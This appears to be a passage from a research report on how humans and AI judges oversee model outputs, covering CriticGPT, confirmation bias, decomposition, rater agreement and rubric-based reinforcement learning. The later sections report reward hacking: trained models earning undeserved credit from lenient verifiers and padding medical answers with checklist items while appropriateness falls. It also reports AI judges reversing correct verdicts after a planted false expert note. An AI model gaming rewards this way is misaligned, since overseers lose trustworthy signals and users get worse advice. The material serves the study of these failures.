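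Raters agreed significantly more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about other questions, including whether it was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed significantly more when they had a planted bug to refer to than when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output with no bug description. To check whether a critique mentions a planted bug, a rater only has to compare it with a short description by the person who planted the bug, whereas judging whether it is comprehensive requires finding every serious bug in the program.

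The planted bugs also seem to have improved the training signal. Critics trained only on critiques of unmodified code did far worse in automatic tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement among raters produced a worse reward model. Another possible cause is that much of the unmodified code contained no serious bug to learn from.

### What the critic added

The human reviewers in the study had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's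 own, and they contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. These reviewers deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added new ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates how much a critique helps, because the first group contained only answers that the critic had flagged, which were likely to be worse to begin with. Some raters may also have believed a mistaken critique.

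Longer critiques were more likely to mention the planted bug, but also to include trivial or invented problems. A long list of objections is a surface feature too, and it can make a review look thorough. The team built a search procedure that could favour longer or shorter critiques, but they don't know what length would help raters most.

In the study's most direct test of human judgment, contractors saw two programs for a difficult competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running either. Giving them an AI critique of each program did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, but the researchers generated only one critique per program, using an early version of the critic. Models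 are now much better at code, so a repeat might succeed. Still, the result shows that an assistant can find many planted bugs in ordinary code without helping people choose between two solutions to a hard problem.

### Checking an answer that is already in view

In the CriticGPT study, raters used AI help to look for faults, but people more often see the AI's answer first and then try to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this second situation in *Confirmation bias*, telling participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

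In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and could then change their answer. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

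Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This had no significant overall benefit, although an exploratory analysis found that they did better on the questions the model got wrong. They moved less toward the model's answer in general, which helps when the model is wrong but can hurt when it is right.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's full answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. Experts judged only about 40% of the listed points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

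After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even on questions where it was wrong, though their confidence rose less on those than on the others. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people who found support for any claim in the answer counted it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, a hospital manager could confirm that the new software can import bookings and feel surer of Plan A, although the plan's flaw lies in what happens if the import fails. Participants in both experiments had recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but that wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

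Misleading material online may explain part of the effect, because a quick search may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. Separating this from the influence of the AI's answer would require a large group to do the same research without seeing that answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people and did not assign them at random. These ten also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

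The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. The narrower spread suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, perhaps because most of them followed GPT-4, although they could also have found the same questions hard. Pooling raters' verdicts can't remove the errors they share.

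A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people working with an AI model outperformed both the model and unaided people. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Many participants may have done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

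### When to ask a person

A developer could ask people only about the questions the AI is likely to get wrong, instead of helping them with every question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5 mini and more than 420 members of the public, using questions on specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. They compared several rules for using the human answer when the model was unsure or people were more confident.

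The best rule was right on 69.3% of the 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. That difference is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from luck. The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The AI's stated confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

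| Experiment | People without AI | AI alone | People with AI, or combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second | 73%, after online research | 75% | 73–74% |
| Xu and colleagues | 50% | 69% | 69% |

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. The help worked mainly by persuading people to adopt correct answers, which does little for a developer who needs people to catch the AI's mistakes.

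People did help detect deception. In 60 conversations designed to test whether judges could detect an AI's hidden aims, the majority human verdict was right on 50 and the AI judge on 49. The two tended to fail on different cases, with people noticing manipulation and the AI judge noticing technical threats. Judging intent may therefore be one of the areas where people can still contribute most, if developers can work out when to rely on them.

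### AI judges also follow a suggested verdict

Giving a judge the means to check the work doesn't prevent deference either, at least when the judge is an AI model. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether an AI agent had completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect the agent's files. For each task, the researchers compared a judge's normal verdict with its verdict after reading one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

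The false note reversed up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the agent. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

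Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 reversed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer (correlations of 0.23 and 0.21), while the two open-weight judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, did so less often (−0.27 and −0.12). These correlations are weak, and difficult tasks may lead to both longer investigations and less secure verdicts. The judges' records are stronger evidence that a lack of checking wasn't the main problem. A panel of three AI models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it.

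Some deference to an expert is reasonable, and the judges couldn't have known that the expert didn't exist. When Sonnet's original verdict was wrong, the note led it to correct the verdict 30% of the time. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. As with people, the difficulty is giving another opinion the right weight when the evidence contradicts it.

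### Splitting a task into smaller parts

Decomposition can reduce deference, since a rater who can check each part has less need to trust anyone. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated the process until only one was left. A rater could judge each summary against the short text it covered, without reading the book. The final book summaries were sensible, and about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

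Their method could miss context from outside a short section. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater with the same passage might have approved that summary. Wu and colleagues also noted that a detail in a mystery novel may look unimportant until the ending.

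Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied decomposition to mathematics in 2023. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in AI-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained to predict these labels scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many solutions to each test problem, its choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Grading the steps also avoids rewarding a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

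Mathematics suits this method because a solution is valid if every step follows from the ones before. Other kinds of reasoning are harder to divide into steps. In its January 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and grade, and that a reward model for them invites reward hacking.

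More recent attempts at decomposition have had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues built a system that split a long answer into factual claims, checked each claim by searching the web, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet combine the results into a verdict. The system was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini split the questions it was least confident about into about nine parts each. The model answered the parts, people answered those on which its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers into a final one. This method was more accurate than people answering the whole question unaided, by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 on fact-finding. It was about 42 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions, though there were only about 15 of those.

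The largest gain, on questions about long texts, is weak evidence about human judgment because people were given only 0.5% of the question parts and the model did nearly all the work. The fact-finding result is more informative because people were given almost half of the parts.

Decomposition did not improve results on the three sets of deception questions. The model had broken down the topic of each conversation instead of the question people were supposed to judge. When an AI assistant was giving gardening advice, for example, the parts were about gardening and none was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered every part correctly without considering the assistant's intent. Decomposition can therefore lead raters back to surface features if whoever divides the task does so by what is visible on the page.

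### A plan whose steps all pass

Suppose the hospital receives a third plan for replacing its appointment software, and five reviewers each check one step.

| Step | What the reviewer checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Close the old system at 6 p.m. on Friday | The clinics have finished for the week | Pass |
| Copy all bookings to the new system, which takes 30 hours | A trial copy took 30 hours | Pass |
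| Compare the copied bookings with the originals, which takes 20 hours | Staff can check every booking in that time | Pass |
| Keep the option of restoring the old system for 48 hours after it closes | The supplier's contract guarantees this | Pass |
| Open the clinics on the new system at 8 a.m. on Monday | Staff have had their training | Pass |

All five verdicts are correct. But the copy finishes at midnight on Saturday and the comparison at 8 p.m. on Sunday, and the hospital can restore the old system only until 6 p.m. on Sunday. If the comparison reveals a serious fault in its last two hours, the hospital can't go back, and it has twelve hours to repair the bookings before patients arrive.

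The fault lies in how the steps fit together, so reviewing any one step more carefully won't reveal it. A sixth reviewer could check whether the old system will still be available when the comparison ends, but somebody has to look at the whole plan to think of that check. Checking every pair of steps soon becomes impractical, since five steps make 10 pairs and 40 steps make 780. It might also miss this fault, which depends on three durations together.

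Small risks also add up. If each of 40 steps has a 2% chance of containing a fault that its reviewer missed, and the faults are independent, the chance that the whole plan has no missed faults is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct, as Lightman's reward model did, accounts for this. But multiplying wouldn't reveal the hospital's timing problem, because each step in that plan is sound on its own.

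Decomposition should help when most faults lie inside single steps, and it frees time for someone to study the connections between steps. It works less well for plans whose steps share a deadline, a budget or a fallback.

### Agreement gained by refining the question

Raters can also make a judgment easier by defining it more precisely. In *LitPivot*, Kambhamettu, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this while testing a tool that helps researchers develop ideas by comparing them with published work. Seventeen researchers each developed one idea with the tool and one with a simpler system. Two of the paper's authors, both experts in the relevant fields, then scored each idea from 1 to 7 on whether it was "well-grounded and well-argued using relevant literature", without knowing which system had produced it.

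Krippendorff's alpha between the two raters was 0.389 at first. It rose to 0.804 after they spent about 140 minutes discussing and refining their guidelines over three rounds. They rated ideas developed with the tool as much better grounded, with an average score of 5.18 compared with 2.59.

The final guidelines may explain some of that agreement. Some of the changes look like clarifications, such as the instruction that the problem, contribution and evaluation should be relevant to one another. But raters also had to ignore how interesting or feasible an idea was, and to assume that participants had described earlier research accurately, which removed the need to check. They also had to take off a point if an idea had no evaluation section, which anyone can see at a glance. As with the guideline changes for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from each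 kind of change. The two raters had also spent hours talking and may have come to share views that aren't in the guidelines, so new raters using only the guidelines would provide a stricter test.

Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledged that their question was narrower. They chose it because judging feasibility or impact requires carrying an idea out, which is consistent with the Stanford results on research proposals. The risk is that someone will treat the resulting score as a measure of overall quality.

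In another part of the same study, two other experts scored feedback from the tool and from an earlier system on broader questions, including whether following the suggestions would lead to a stronger paper. Their alphas ranged from −0.33 to 0.11, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict, or less. Yet both gave the new tool's suggestions higher average scores, by 1.87 and 2.00 points. Raters can disagree about individual items and still agree on which system is better overall, so a low alpha isn't always a reason to narrow the question.

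In counselling, *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) scored AI counsellors on "goal persistence", or keeping a conversation directed at the client's goal without being pushy. AI judges' agreement on whether a reply reached a set level rose from a kappa of 0.33 to 0.60 when a new rubric required them to quote the relevant words. Human coders' agreement on goal persistence averaged only 0.13, on a different version of kappa. One coder had given high scores to the pushy replies that the measure was supposed to exclude. The rubric made the AI judges more consistent, but it didn't settle what people meant by persistence.

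### Can higher agreement make a measure worse?

In the 1950s, psychologists debated a related problem, that making a test more reliable can make it less valid. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, explains that Jane Loevinger named the paradox in 1954, after others had noticed it. If a test has ten equally difficult questions and each measures ability perfectly, anyone who can answer one can answer all ten, so the only possible scores are zero and ten. The test is perfectly reliable, but it can't distinguish a candidate who can only just answer the questions from the best in the country.

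With normally distributed ability and questions that half of the candidates can answer, the figures are:

| How closely each question tracks ability (correlation) | Reliability of the total score | Correlation of the total score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that ordinary correlation is the wrong measure of validity here. With a more suitable measure, the paradox occurs over a smaller range but doesn't disappear. He added that people often greatly exaggerated how much it occurs in real tests.

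The attenuation paradox concerns test questions and applies to raters only by analogy. Two raters who agreed to give every idea either a 1 or a 7 might match more often but lose the differences in between. In Loevinger's case, the questions all measure the right ability but lose detail. The LitPivot guidelines raise a different concern because narrower guidelines can make raters measure something else. The paradox refutes the assumption that higher reliability must bring higher validity, but it doesn't show that the LitPivot scores became less valid.

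Whether it helps to have raters judge a narrower quality depends on how closely that quality correlates with the one that matters. Suppose raters judge the overall quality of plans with a reliability of 0.389, and a narrower quality, such as how well a plan cites its evidence, with a reliability of 0.804. If their errors are independent, a single rating of overall quality correlates with actual overall quality at √0.389, or 0.62, and a single rating of the narrower quality correlates with that quality at √0.804, or 0.90. The narrow rating then predicts overall quality better only if the two qualities correlate at more than 0.62/0.90, or about 0.70.

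The required correlation rises to 0.79 with two raters and 0.94 with ten, because averaging removes much of the noise from the broad rating but can't restore what the narrow one leaves out. A developer who can hire many independent raters therefore has less to gain from narrowing the question. If the raters share a bias toward polish, a narrower question that avoids it may help more than this calculation implies.

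CriticGPT's planted bugs narrowed the question too, but the person who planted each bug knew it was real, so raters could agree about a real error. Even so, the narrowing led CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A hospital could get near-perfect agreement by having raters check only whether a plan includes a way back to the old system, but the five-step plan would pass that check.

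## Do rubrics keep the reward tied to substance?

A check for whether a plan includes a way back to the old system is a rubric with one criterion. Developers who train models on rubrics use longer lists of criteria, usually a different list for each request. An AI judge, often called a verifier, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Because nobody has to judge the response as a whole, a tidy layout should add nothing to the reward unless a criterion covers it.

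### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

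| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the test result behind the formula | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 |

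The verifier answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose earns 4.3 of the 5.3 available points, a reward of 0.81, even though the question asked for the dose.

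In training, the model writes 16 answers to each question. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes rubrics written for a single request from a constitution, which applies the same principles to every request.

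### Where rubrics have helped

The best of these rubric-trained models outscored a model trained on an AI judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues also trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The score was 23.9% with direct ratings and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. Direct ratings from a judge given a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain was available without a rubric.

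HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is itself graded with rubrics, using about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for 5,000 medical conversations. A model trained on rubrics might do well on it partly by learning what usually earns points on rubrics. GPQA has no rubrics, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the answers improved.

Even physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench has 34 consensus criteria that apply across many conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the average physician's agreement with other physicians on these criteria was a balanced F1 of 0.65. This measure weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, and guessing would score about 0.5. Agreement ranged from 0.57 on complex responses to 0.74 on tasks with health data.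 Splitting quality into criteria evidently doesn't remove the abstract judgments, since physicians must still decide whether a referral is clear enough.

Rubrics have worked well for writing, which has no answer key. In the same paper, training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on writing rubrics raised its score from 49.2 to 64.6 out of 100 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative-writing test. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

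### Lenient verifiers

Medicine has been harder. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

To study the first, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just started getting credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

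| Verifier | New credits that were wrong, medicine | New credits that were wrong, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit the model received was for things its answers did not contain. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit in medicine.

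The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred statements the answers never made, or accepted a related point in place of the specific one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The experts who marked research plans for Goel and colleagues were similarly lenient, passing a criterion if the plan addressed it at all.

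Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench, so some of their gain there may consist of credits like these, though probably not all of it. When Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade their own models on HealthBench, training with the weak verifier raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293, but it then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the score ended at 0.316.

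### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

A better verifier did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, their ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

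The judges without the rubric still had instructions in their prompt to score a shorter, accurate response above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. That rule is sensible, but it works against the trained model's style, and different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics contain. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

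A presence criterion can reward real medical knowledge. About half of the total weight went to specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But the criterion rewards that assertion regardless of what else the answer says, and a model can earn more reward by saying more. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), although the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). Longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

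The imbalance is partly inherent in the task, because a physician can list the facts a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench's criteria are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions. This doesn't prove that the less lopsided criteria caused the smaller drop, since the questions also differed and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

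### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the two effects separately. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the weighted sum, then scored it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and cover whether the answer makes the right decision for this person. Over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to an average of 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

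In one HealthBench conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of them requires any referral to emergency care to be brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking help.

The size of the fall depends on which model judges it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but does worse on complex responses. With a judge from the same family as the verifier, the score fell by only 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every model much lower scores, but the trained model still scored less than half as high as the untrained one (14.4 against 33.7).

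The researchers found the incentive before any training took place by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore omit its most important recommendation and still earn a higher reward by naming one more checklist item.

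### When nine out of ten is a failing plan

Suppose the hospital scores its two original plans with a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria. Four concern the switch-over: the plan must give a date for closing the old system, identify who will copy the bookings, arrange technical support for the weekend, and keep the old system running until staff have checked the copy. The last of these is critical. The other six cover matters such as the budget and staff training.

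Plan A meets every criterion except the critical one, so it scores 0.9. Plan B meets all four switch-over criteria and three of the other six, so it scores 0.7. Training on this reward would favour Plan A, which puts the bookings at risk.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the four switch-over criteria form a group, Plan A loses all four points and scores 0.6. Plan B still scores 0.7 if the other six criteria remain separate.

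Grouping also changes which improvements increase the reward most. Suppose the model meets each of the three easy switch-over criteria 90% of the time and the critical one 20% of the time, independently. Under the sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any one criterion adds 0.01 to the average reward. With the group, the same gain adds 0.4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.029, on the critical criterion, but only about 0.006 on an easy one.

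Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a sentence describing what would make the whole group fail, whatever else the answer contains. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups, and the group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. When the researchers tested the new reward on edited answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas it had not lowered the score under the weighted sum.

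After training with ProRubric, coverage was 35.0 and appropriateness was only 36.8, which is 10.8 points higher than after training on the weighted sum but still 17.3 below the untrained model. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material in one can make up for a failure in another. The answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, showed the same pattern, with appropriateness at 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

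### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mostly blames adding the criteria up. The second paper has the best evidence for both views because its researchers changed the scoring formula and the criteria separately.

| Medical training, Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
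| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric with the same added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, so the formula for combining criteria must matter. Formulas other than strict grouping also work. Giving partial credit within each group produced 36.3, and having the verifier read the whole list and give a single score did as well as ProRubric.

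That last result could have another explanation. A verifier that gives one overall score can also consider qualities the list doesn't mention, such as whether the advice is hard to find, so it may have made up for some missing criteria.

Adding a criterion while still summing the scores helped almost as much as grouping. Under the new criterion, an answer had to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used to measure success, so its gain comes partly from training for the test. But adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness by a further 6.3 points, so the two changes seem to correct partly different faults.

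When applying the added criterion, the verifier detected unwanted additions to an answer but mostly missed the removal of its main point. It marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing. That figure rose to 82% when the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric and to 81% when they inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation, but only to 57% when they deleted the answer's key sentence.

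Length alone doesn't seem to explain the damage. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't fully rule out length. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, regrouping the criteria in their original wording recovered little, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups made much difference. The disputed cause may therefore differ by field.

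A simpler method beat all of these on appropriateness. The researchers sampled answers in groups of six and fine-tuned the model to imitate the one with the best rubric score in each group. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Some of the benefit may come from the quality of the samples. The method also reduced scores on other tests, including by 12 points on GPQA-Diamond for the larger model. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can be good enough for choosing among a few answers but a poor target for hundreds of steps of optimisation.

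### Design rules

Rubrics should be specific to the request, and whoever writes them should have a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. In their HealthBench test, model-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9% when the model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. Rubrics written by physicians led to 34.8%, so the reference answer seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubric.

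A rubric also needs criteria for what an answer should leave out, but these are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, with a score of 37.2% either way. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict the policy's mistakes. The added criterion in the ProRubric experiments did help, so it is worth testing whether a prohibition changes the reward before relying on it. This takes little work, since developers can edit a few hundred answers and rescore them.

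Requirements that are useless without one another belong in a group. Raising the weight of the critical one is a weaker remedy. If the hospital triples that weight, Plans A and B tie at 0.75. In the ProRubric experiments, tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates and formatting gave an appropriateness score of 25.3, no better than before. Grouping also has drawbacks. With all the criteria in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, which gave the model nothing to learn from. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards a broad survey of the literature, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum, at 61.1 against 62.9.

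The verifier also needs to be tested. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. As the verifier, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where a heart patient lives, because check-up schedules vary by region. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met. Developers can run this test before training, without human ratings.

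Finally, developers should measure quality in a second way during training and be ready to stop. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded a model every 20 steps while GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per word, so developers don't use it for every reward, but occasional checks are affordable. These checks should cover more than the fault the developer set out to fix, since correcting one bias can strengthen another.

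Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed while training was improving the answers. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifier's own score gave no such signal.

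### Changing the rubric during training

Several later methods try to make the rubric harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the larger model's average score late in training was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% with the full rubric. Leaving out similar criteria together worked even better, because a near-duplicate could no longer keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse than using the full rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% in medicine.

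Random omission slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The science score still fell by about 16 points from its peak, and stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have produced a model scoring 67.5%. Random omission is most useful to a developer who can't tell when training has reached that point.

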